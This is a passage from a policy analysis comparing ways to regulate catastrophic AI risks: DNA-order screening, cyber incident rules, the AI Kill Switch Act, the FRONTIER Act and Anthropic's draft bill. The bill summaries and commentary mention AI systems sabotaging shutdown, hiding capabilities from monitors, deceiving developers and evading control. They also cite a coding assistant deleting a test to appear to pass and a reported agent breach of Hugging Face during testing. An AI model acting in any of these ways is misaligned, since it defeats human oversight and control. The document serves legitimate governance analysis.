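The twenty jurisdictions may still have defences where the study shows gaps. It covers only rules aimed deliberately at general-purpose AI and leaves out national security and defence, so an ordinary law against making biological weapons wouldn't appear in it. But the study provides no evidence that the mechanism behind the financial guidance, a long relationship between supervisor and firm, would work for companies that have never had a supervisor, which include AI developers and many DNA suppliers. For them, the case for separate instruments has to rest on particular laws.

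### Biology: checking orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is before filling, delaying or refusing the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a pathogen and having one.

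American policy on screening has changed several times. As *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts, the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI then made screening a condition of federal funding, and a new order in 2025 undid that and left the future of screening uncertain. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, sets out how it works:

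1. The policy binds anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research. They may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that print them only from certified suppliers.
2. An order of 50 or more nucleotides (the individual "letters" of the sequence) triggers the check. To keep its certificate, a supplier must run each such order through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify the customer and keep records for at least eight years.
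3. If the software flags an order, the screener reports it to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers report any concern they can't resolve.
4. NIST tests screeners and suppliers with mock attacks. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

Benchtop machines need a separate rule because they let a laboratory make DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier. The policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

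The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its biggest weakness is that it applies only to federally funded research. A privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing, and a supplier that serves only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president can also rewrite the policy. Two bipartisan bills would go further. One, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

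Support for a binding law is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that life scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in June, and ChinaTalk lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the letter's backers. The rule would fall mainly on synthesis companies rather than AI companies, but the synthesis industry seems willing too, since NTI reports that major American suppliers have backed legislation for the whole US market. Responsible suppliers currently have to compete with firms that skip the checks.

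*UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is for everyone in the country who makes or uses synthetic DNA, but the government describes it as voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering changing the law to require screening. The European Commission included screening duties in its December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act. RAND, an American research organisation, has since compared the costs and benefits of several EU options to help legislators choose among them.

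The differences between countries matter because DNA is easy to post. About 34% of the world's synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, and a customer turned away by suppliers in one country can try those in another. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, note that many providers, particularly in poorer countries, are not required to screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful and suggests that American rules on market access could spread screening, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Such rules would give a foreign supplier a reason to buy screening software, but wouldn't by themselves give it a reason to refuse a suspicious order from outside the United States.

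DNA screening would have two further limits even if every country joined. Its databases list known dangers, and an AI system might design a harmful sequence that resembles none of them. NTI therefore wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. DNA screening also does nothing about chemical weapons, since anyone who wanted to make the VX from the drug-discovery experiment would go to a chemical supplier. One pathway in the frontier laws thus needs at least two downstream instruments.

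### Cyberattack: reporting incidents and securing products

Cyberattacks have no chokepoint as narrow as the DNA supplier, because an attacker can carry out the whole attack on computers they already have or can rent. Downstream law instead applies to the victims, who have to report intrusions, and to the makers of the products that attackers break into.

Indian officials have stretched an existing reporting duty to cover AI. Their guidance lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that trigger a duty to notify CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, within six hours. Schwab and colleagues found that India's reporting provisions fall on public authorities, on companies that deploy or supply AI systems, and on online intermediaries, but never on the developer of a general-purpose model. One advantage of using an existing duty is that organisations already know whom to call. But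 enforcement is weaker than one might expect from the short deadline, because most reporting routes that governments borrow from older regimes rest on guidance. Of the 27 reporting provisions in the twenty jurisdictions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report.

A borrowed reporting duty also keeps its old trigger unless someone rewrites it. Even a serious AI incident may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service interruption or suspicious payment. India rewrote part of its trigger, and so did Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, which tells banks to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. A harder problem is that each organisation reports only on its own systems. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument that gives any body the job of combining reports across models and companies, so nobody is responsible for noticing when the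 same failure appears in several places.

Product-security law acts earlier. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold on the EU market, from routers to operating systems, to sell products free of known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a set period. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. National regulators enforce the act and can take products off the market. For the most serious breaches, they can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules apply whether a person or a model found the vulnerability, so the protection is the same against an American, Chinese or stolen model.

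The act's weak point is that its protection comes slowly. As adopted, its reporting duties start in September 2026 and its main security requirements in December 2027. Those requirements mostly don't apply to products already on the market by then, and power stations and hospitals keep their equipment for many years. Customers may also never install the updates a manufacturer issues. Even the 24-hour reporting deadline, which is tight for a company's lawyers, leaves a long time for an automated attack.

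### Loss of control: the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, is the nearest thing to a dedicated instrument for loss of control. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would add one section to the Homeland Security Act and create no new agency.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company that operates the system has duties only if it also offers the system to others, for instance through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would revise the definitions every year.

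Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop the system from running, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In writing the rules, officials would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an older version. They would also have to weigh the risk that switching off a system disrupts critical infrastructure.

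A "covered incident" triggers everything else. The term includes four kinds of event:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
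- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The company must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary may determine that an incident has occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company must then preserve the model and its records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed the order, which the department then checks. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails, but the company can still go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

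Ordinary violations cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order costs up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would owe a full year's qualifying revenue after 25 days.

The casualty threshold is a fifth of California's, and three of the four kinds of incident need no casualties. That makes sense for this pathway, since a government that waits for deaths before trying to shut a system down may no longer be able to. But the definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very wide. It could cover a coding assistant that deletes a test so that its program appears to pass, since the assistant is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Unless the department interprets the definition sensibly, companies could send so many reports of small misbehaviour that officials miss a serious incident.

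The bill has other gaps. A company can shut down its own servers but not the copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, and a developer that gives its model away may never earn $500 million from it. The duties don't apply to a system kept entirely in-house, and events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count as incidents, so it is doubtful whether the bill would have covered OpenAI's July 2026 breach. The reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident, which a system that conceals its actions well may delay indefinitely. The bill also requires an off switch but leaves the published standards for shutting a system down voluntary.

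In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress began in January.

### A pathway with no natural regulator

Loss of control is the awkward case for using existing bodies to handle each pathway, because none of them has handled it before. Under the bill, Congress would assign it to one of them, CISA. Governments have often given AI roles to existing bodies. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI in the twenty jurisdictions, and 113 of them existed before they acquired that role. Few of them were obvious AI regulators beforehand. CISA is a plausible choice, since a system that escapes its operators and spreads through other people's networks would look to those people much like an intruder.

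However, giving an agency responsibility for a risk doesn't give it the knowledge to handle that risk. The case for letting biosecurity officials handle pathogens is that they already understand pathogens. CISA's expertise is in networks, not in detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers. Even if CISA hired some of the few specialists who can do that, it would be learning the subject from the beginning, much as a new agency would, so it would have little of an existing agency's usual advantage in expertise.

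The Kill Switch Act also lacks the other main advantage of separate instruments. DNA screening and product security work no matter who built the model, but a shutdown order works only on a company that the government can reach and that still controls the system. The Act is therefore an upstream control on frontier developers, even though it deals with a single pathway and uses an existing department.

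A defender of separate instruments can accept all this and call one upstream law for one pathway a small exception, but it would be hard to keep small. To use the power well, Homeland Security would need staff who can examine the most capable models and judge what they might do. It would then be hard to explain why those staff should check whether a model resists being switched off but not whether it can help someone design a virus.

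## The case for one narrow law on frontier developers beside sector rules

A single law on frontier developers would let the same staff make both checks, which is the starting point of the layered design. Its supporters propose that whoever oversees the developer deal with dangers that testers can find in the model before any customer has used it, and that sector regulators deal with those that depend on how a hospital or a bank uses it.

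A narrow law on frontier developers would cost little to enforce because there are so few of them. A federal draft of June 2026 would have covered firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). A thief who copies a poorly guarded model gets whatever help it can give with biological viruses and with hacking. Guarding the model properly protects against both, and under a single law the health and cybersecurity agencies don't have to send separate inspectors to the same building. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican backer of the bill that followed the draft, praised it for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the front of the field (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

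That bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Their June draft ran to 269 pages and also covered fraud, workforce research and education, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill covers only frontier developers and would define in law the boundary between the two layers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in a few areas, but would not affect generally applicable laws or rules on those who deploy or use AI.

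But the FRONTIER Act would leave sector rules alone without adding any, so if Congress passed nothing else, the gaps in DNA screening would remain. Frontier and sector regulators also need to share information. According to the summary, incident reports go to a Commerce Department official and to state attorneys general who ask for them, but not to any health, energy or financial regulator. If a developer found that its model gave new help with a particular toxin, the officials who set the rules for DNA orders would hear about it only if Commerce told them.

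### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act is the best example of the mechanism because it has all the parts. Imagine a company that has earned $8 billion and spent $14 billion on AI over the past three years, and is training a new model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the sponsors' summary, it would go through these steps:

1. The company works out which duties it has. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The company in the example is very large, so the duties of all three tiers apply.
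2. It looks up which dangers count. The harm must reach the same threshold as in California (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage). The model must also have done one of three things. It gave help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or it evaded the control of its developer or user.
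3. It decides what level of capability would be dangerous and assesses the model against that level. It then has to consider the results before it releases the model and before it uses the model internally.
4. It sets out its methods in a safety framework, which it must publish and follow. The framework also covers the protection of the model's weights and the response to incidents. A Commerce official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, sets minimum requirements. Each new model needs a public report on its capabilities and risks as well.
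5. Outsiders check the work. Every year an auditor examines whether the company has kept to its framework. An independent verification organisation, which needs a federal licence, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Only very large developers must hire one.
6. The company reports critical safety incidents. These include theft of the weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.
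7. If the verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal of a final order needs a fresh finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

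Each violation of the reporting and verification duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company that only just reached the top tier would have annual revenue of about $1.7 billion, so a violation lasting a year could cost it more than a fifth of that. The penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

The outside checks are the main advance on California's law. SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and holds them to it, but it doesn't require anyone independent to verify what they say, a weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) puts at the head of its criticisms. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". (He had vetoed a stricter one, SB 1047, the year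 before.)

The incident rules also differ. Under California's SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. In July 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The breach began inside an internal test and caused no known injuries, so it wouldn't be reportable as loss of control under SB 53. It probably would be under the FRONTIER Act, although a lawyer could argue that the agent had been too zealous in following instructions to practise hacking and hadn't escaped control.

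A duty to report an escape also does not require developers to prevent one. After the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on model containment to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### Weak points in the mechanism

The computing threshold will probably miss more dangerous models over time. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in efficiency, but it only gives the power to raise them. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After three years, abilities that now take 10²⁶ operations to train would take an eighth as many, and the under secretary couldn't lower the threshold to match. The leading companies would still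 be covered, since they keep training larger models. Companies a few years behind them might not be, even though their models could do everything that had worried Congress.

The revenue test would leave a laboratory that spent $12 billion on AI but sold nothing outside both of the upper tiers. It would have to report incidents, but it would need no safety framework or audit. It would also have to publish a report on any model it released, but it might never release one. The secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but would have little information on which to base the order.

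The bill covers only models built on broad data for general use, so it excludes specialist biological tools whatever they cost to train. Chin considered the combination of such tools with language models the clearer danger for biological weapons, and the upstream layer would cover only the language models in that combination. Supporters of the layered design can answer that sector rules such as DNA screening exist for this purpose, but that answer depends on how well the screening works.

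Another difficulty is the standard that the verification organisations apply. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits a year and carries a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the model passes by a factor of a hundred, yet few people would call that chance of such an attack acceptable. A verifier could give disasters much more weight, but the definition doesn't require it, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

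They may not have good methods either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its tests and third-party audits relied on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act would face the same problem. An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan that includes its benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary must find every element adequate. If adequate methods don't exist yet, the under secretary would have to either license nobody or license organisations whose approval would mean little.

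Supporters think competition will improve the methods. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the bill because it draws on the industry's specialists and leaves Commerce to set the licensing criteria. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification, points out that the statute doesn't require one fixed way of testing, and that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. The argument is good when applied to problems that occur often, such as stolen data or small breakouts, but weaker for catastrophes, because a careless verifier could have a clean record for years if nothing terrible had happened yet.

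Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill may already let the secretary act early. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that is still some way off. But a court might well prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", so Fathom has reason to want a clearer power.

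The July bill lets anyone at a frontier company send the under secretary a confidential report but doesn't protect them from losing their job for it, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. The June draft did protect whistleblowers. It would also have put a Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in charge and given it $300 million over three years. That office already works voluntarily with several frontier developers. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the July bill never mentions the center and gives nearly all its duties to the new under secretary. The case for a shared upstream regulator depends heavily on pooling the few people who can test these models, so it would be strange to pass over an office that already does some of the work.

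### The main laws and proposals compared

The American laws resemble one another closely. California's SB 53 came first, and New York's text for frontier developers, as posted on the State Senate's website, opens its definition of catastrophic risk with the same words. Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes that the FRONTIER Act would displace. The EU AI Act is much broader, but its chapter on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and the safety chapter of the Code of Practice play the same upstream role as the American laws.

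| | Developers covered | Named risks | Responsible body | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Those whose general-purpose models have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test | No fixed list; large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | European Commission, through its AI Office | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
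| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers of those models that choose to sign | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; any others the developer identifies | AI Office | None of its own; the Act's powers apply |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattack or serious crime; evasion of control | Office of Emergency Services for reports; attorney general for penalties | None |
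| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much as in California | Much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general for penalties | None |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | California's list, plus help with cyber weapons | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
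| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Biological weapons, cyberattack and evasion of control, in press accounts | Commerce Department | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

The row for Anthropic takes its coverage from the company's June policy framework, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Because the framework joins its criteria with "or", it would cover the laboratory with huge spending and no sales, which falls outside the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers.

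On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under the revision, it would override only state laws that protect people less than the bill does, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found that no revised bill text had followed.

Europe's threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test, so it can reach a smaller company with one powerful model. Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. The EU Code sets its deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. Sorting by harm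 seems sensible in a law that covers several pathways to harm, since a day's delay does more damage during a fast cyberattack than after most other incidents.

The FRONTIER Act's list would also cover attacks that a human hacker directs, which California's list does not. It adds cyber weapons to the kinds of help that count, so the federal bill would apply to a model that only writes the tools for an attack.

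### Should the list of risks be closed?

All the American texts in the table have a closed list of harms, so a harm outside it doesn't count however many people die. With a closed list, a company knows what to test for, a verifier knows what to check, and a court can tell whether an official has gone beyond the law. The list also stops a power designed for catastrophes from becoming a general power over AI, which matters more when the law lets the government shut a product down.

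Suppose several grid operators use the same model to balance supply, and on a freezing night it makes the same mistake for all of them and sixty people die. Despite the number of deaths, this probably isn't a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, because the model hasn't helped anyone build a weapon, attacked anything or escaped anyone's control. A defender of the layered design would say the Act is right to leave this case out, because energy regulators are responsible for how utilities run the grid. That is a fair reply for harms that belong to a sector, but not for mass manipulation, which is also missing from the American lists and has no obvious regulator outside election and broadcasting law.

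A closed list can still cover unforeseen harms. "Evading control" describes what a model does, regardless of how it causes harm, so it covers an escaped model that kills people in a way nobody had imagined. The weapons and cyberattack categories are narrower. If a dangerous new ability involved no escape, weapon or crime, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it, because the FRONTIER Act's rulemaking section gives the under secretary no express power to add to the list.

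The EU leaves its list of risks open. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its scale and the interests it threatens, and the Code sets out a procedure for identifying such risks. A developer that signs must always examine the four risks the Code names. It must also list other risks its model might pose, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. It then considers whether each risk stems from the model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. Any that qualify go through the same analysis and mitigation as the four named risks.

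The duty's weakness is that it relies on the company to do the searching. A company that identifies a fifth risk makes more work for itself, so it has a reason not to look hard, and the AI Office would struggle to punish it for missing something nobody else had noticed. Still, unlike the American lists, the duty requires the company to search and gives the AI Office a basis for asking about a new danger before the legislature has acted.

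Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a more open-ended definition in the United States. His bill, published in July (Sen. Warner's office, 2026), defines a frontier model by its performance at "tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The definition has no computing threshold, so a small but dangerous model could qualify. But this also makes it hard for a company to tell in advance whether its model qualifies.

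A legislature could get most of the benefits of open and closed lists of risks by using them for different purposes. An open list does little harm when companies only have to look for unfamiliar risks and tell a regulator about them, which is a fairly light duty. Shutdown orders and large fines need the certainty of a closed list. An agency could then report which newly discovered risks belonged on the closed list. Companies would have to do some extra testing, but this arrangement would address the argument from unidentified pathways, one of the better arguments for a comprehensive programme, without giving an agency power over everything.

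### Anthropic's draft and the role of Commerce

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports and outside evaluation. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's threshold, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Press accounts mention only biological weapons, although California's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. That may be shorthand, since the draft reportedly borrows from California's wording.

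The draft differs most from the FRONTIER Act in how the government would stop a model. Even if Commerce had found an imminent risk, it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. No other federal agency or officer could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Anthropic isn't alone, however, in proposing an exclusive role for Commerce. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency order the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Either version would clash with the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives Homeland Security a shutdown power. If Congress passed that act and the FRONTIER Act as written, Homeland Security might be unable to use its power in the worst cases, because those are reserved for Commerce. Exclusivity gives a company one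 procedure and one set of officials to deal with, but if Commerce is slow or its secretary is unwilling to act, nobody else in the federal government can step in.

Anthropic has its own reasons to want an orderly procedure, after export controls took its newest models offline in June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the company would also be subject to the law it was drafting.

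Outside reactions were mixed. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argues that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He also worries that an evaluator chosen by the company may be the government's only source of information from inside it. He thinks the casualty threshold is far too high, because the Hugging Face breach wouldn't have met it.

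Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a public reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino says the company wants courts to be able to act on AI as quickly as they can in workplace-safety emergencies, with a standard of proof high enough to prevent abuse but low enough for the power to be usable. He took the threshold from California law and accepts that it is probably time to reconsider it. He also says the draft wouldn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. Commerce administers export controls, so a ban on other agencies needn't affect them, but if press accounts of the ban are right, it is hard to see which other powers would survive.

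Mowshowitz seems to overstate his case on reporting. He writes that a breach like the one at Hugging Face would trigger nothing, but Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems. The draft also lets a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which Mowshowitz calls a big improvement on earlier proposals. Cimino promises further changes, including a clearer role for the states in setting standards for evaluators, and says the company is considering how to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. None of this was in the leaked text.

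How much the need for a judge's approval matters depends on the pathway. If tests show that an unreleased model gives dangerous help with pathogens, a day or two in court does little harm, because the company can hold the model back in the meantime. If agents are already spreading through other people's networks, a few hours could decide whether anyone can still stop them. Court approval needn't be slow, because a judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, as happens in workplace-safety cases. But the official would still have to assemble evidence before acting, while the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act on a preliminary finding and defend it afterwards. For loss of control, acting first is safer, and the Act's 45-day limit and the company's right to a hearing are reasonable protections against misuse.

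A comprehensive programme would include much of the same machinery, and a supporter of separate instruments could accept parts of it for loss of control. The choice between the three positions depends on other questions. One is how much the pathways have in common. If testing a model for hacking revealed nothing about its knowledge of biological viruses, there would be little reason to put both under one law. Another is how much effort coordination takes, both between separate agencies and inside a single body that has taken over their jobs. The third is which design a legislature can enact and then keep in force once the regulated companies, the states and the next administration have responded to it.

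## How much the pathways have in common

A government gains from planning for several risks together if one measure reduces many of them at once, but if each risk needs its own measure, joint planning mostly adds coordination work. People on both sides of the debate tend to assume they know which is the case, although little of the evidence comes from measurement.

### What the causal chains share

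Chin compares six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage from AI's use of energy; and war brought on by a race between states. Chin describes each along seven dimensions. For the three risks that frontier developers usually test for, the descriptions match on five of the seven.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Weapons | Cyberattack | Sudden loss of control |
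|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate harm or accident | Intentional | Intentional | Variable |
| Competency | Harm from a model's success or its failure | Competent | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Whether humans or AIs act | Humans | Variable | AI |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Single | Single | Single |
| Linearity | A direct chain or feedback and cascades | Linear | Linear | Linear |
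| Reach | Harm to those involved or to outsiders | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | A direct effect or a knock-on effect | First | First | First |

Chin then matches countermeasures to the answers. Testing a model's capabilities addresses harms that come from its competence, so it applies to all three risks. Customer checks and stronger security apply where somebody intends the harm, which covers weapons, cyberattack and only some cases of lost control. Tools for monitoring AI agents apply where an AI is acting, so they do little against a person who asks a chatbot about viruses.

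The step-by-step chains also share their first two steps. A developer builds and deploys a capable model, and then a person or the model itself uses the capability. The later steps differ from one risk to the next, so a shared measure has to work within the first two.

The other three risks have much less in common with the three in the table. Environmental damage starts with data centres, and geopolitical risk with bad relations between states, so no test of a model would reveal either. Geopolitical risk differs from weapons on all seven dimensions. Its countermeasures are diplomatic, while those for environmental damage include efficient data centres and clean energy. A single programme could share a good deal of work across the three risks in the table, but little across all six.

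This evidence has limits. Chin picked the first three risks because developers already build their capability tests around them, so we should expect capability testing to suit all three. Chin picked the others partly because they differed. The labels are also subjective, as Chin admits. Weapons count as "internalised", for example, although most people killed by an engineered pandemic would have had no part in causing it. For gradual loss of control, Chin's discussion and summary table differ on two dimensions. Chin also assigns no probabilities, so the study can't show how much of the total risk passes through the shared steps.

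Two risks can also need separate tests of the same kind. Virologists can judge a model's advice on growing a pathogen but not the model's hacking, even if the same staff get the model to show both abilities.

### What experts expect of shared measures

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked specialists which measures would work against which risks. They took 27 measures from the literature, refined the list at a workshop, and invited 303 people to rate the measures. The 76 who completed the survey specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

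Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether each measure would reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors (including by cyberattack), damage to democratic processes, weapons and other threats to public health, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

Between 62% and 87% of respondents agreed, depending on the risk, that third-party audits before deployment would reduce it, and almost two-thirds put third-party audits in their top ten. Agreement ranged from 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, and from 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment. The range was wider for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, from 51% to 84%, which suggests that the value of filtering depends more on the risk.

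Majority support across four such different risks is consistent with some measures being shared. But this is opinion, and the survey's instructions made it more favourable than usual. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Supporters of the three designs disagree on those points.

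Agreement that a measure works also doesn't show how well it works. Someone who expects audits to reduce a risk by 2% and someone who expects 50% can both tick "agree". In the preliminary workshop survey of 15 people, no measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority, and the participants thought a portfolio of measures would be necessary.

The sample is also a weakness. Only a quarter of the people invited completed the survey, and people from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Twelve respondents specialised in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and eight in critical infrastructure, so most of the ratings on those subjects came from people in other fields.

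Two omissions matter more for the choice between designs. The four risks did not include loss of control, and all 27 measures were ones a developer would take, so nobody compared auditing a model with screening DNA orders or hardening a power grid. The survey gives reasonable support to the idea that some upstream measures help against several risks, but no support to the idea that they are a better use of money than downstream measures aimed at one.

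Uuk and colleagues themselves call for empirical evidence, such as changes in the number of incidents after a measure takes effect. The Hugging Face breach has since provided a little evidence about incident reporting and monitoring, though from a single company.

### How one risk feeds another

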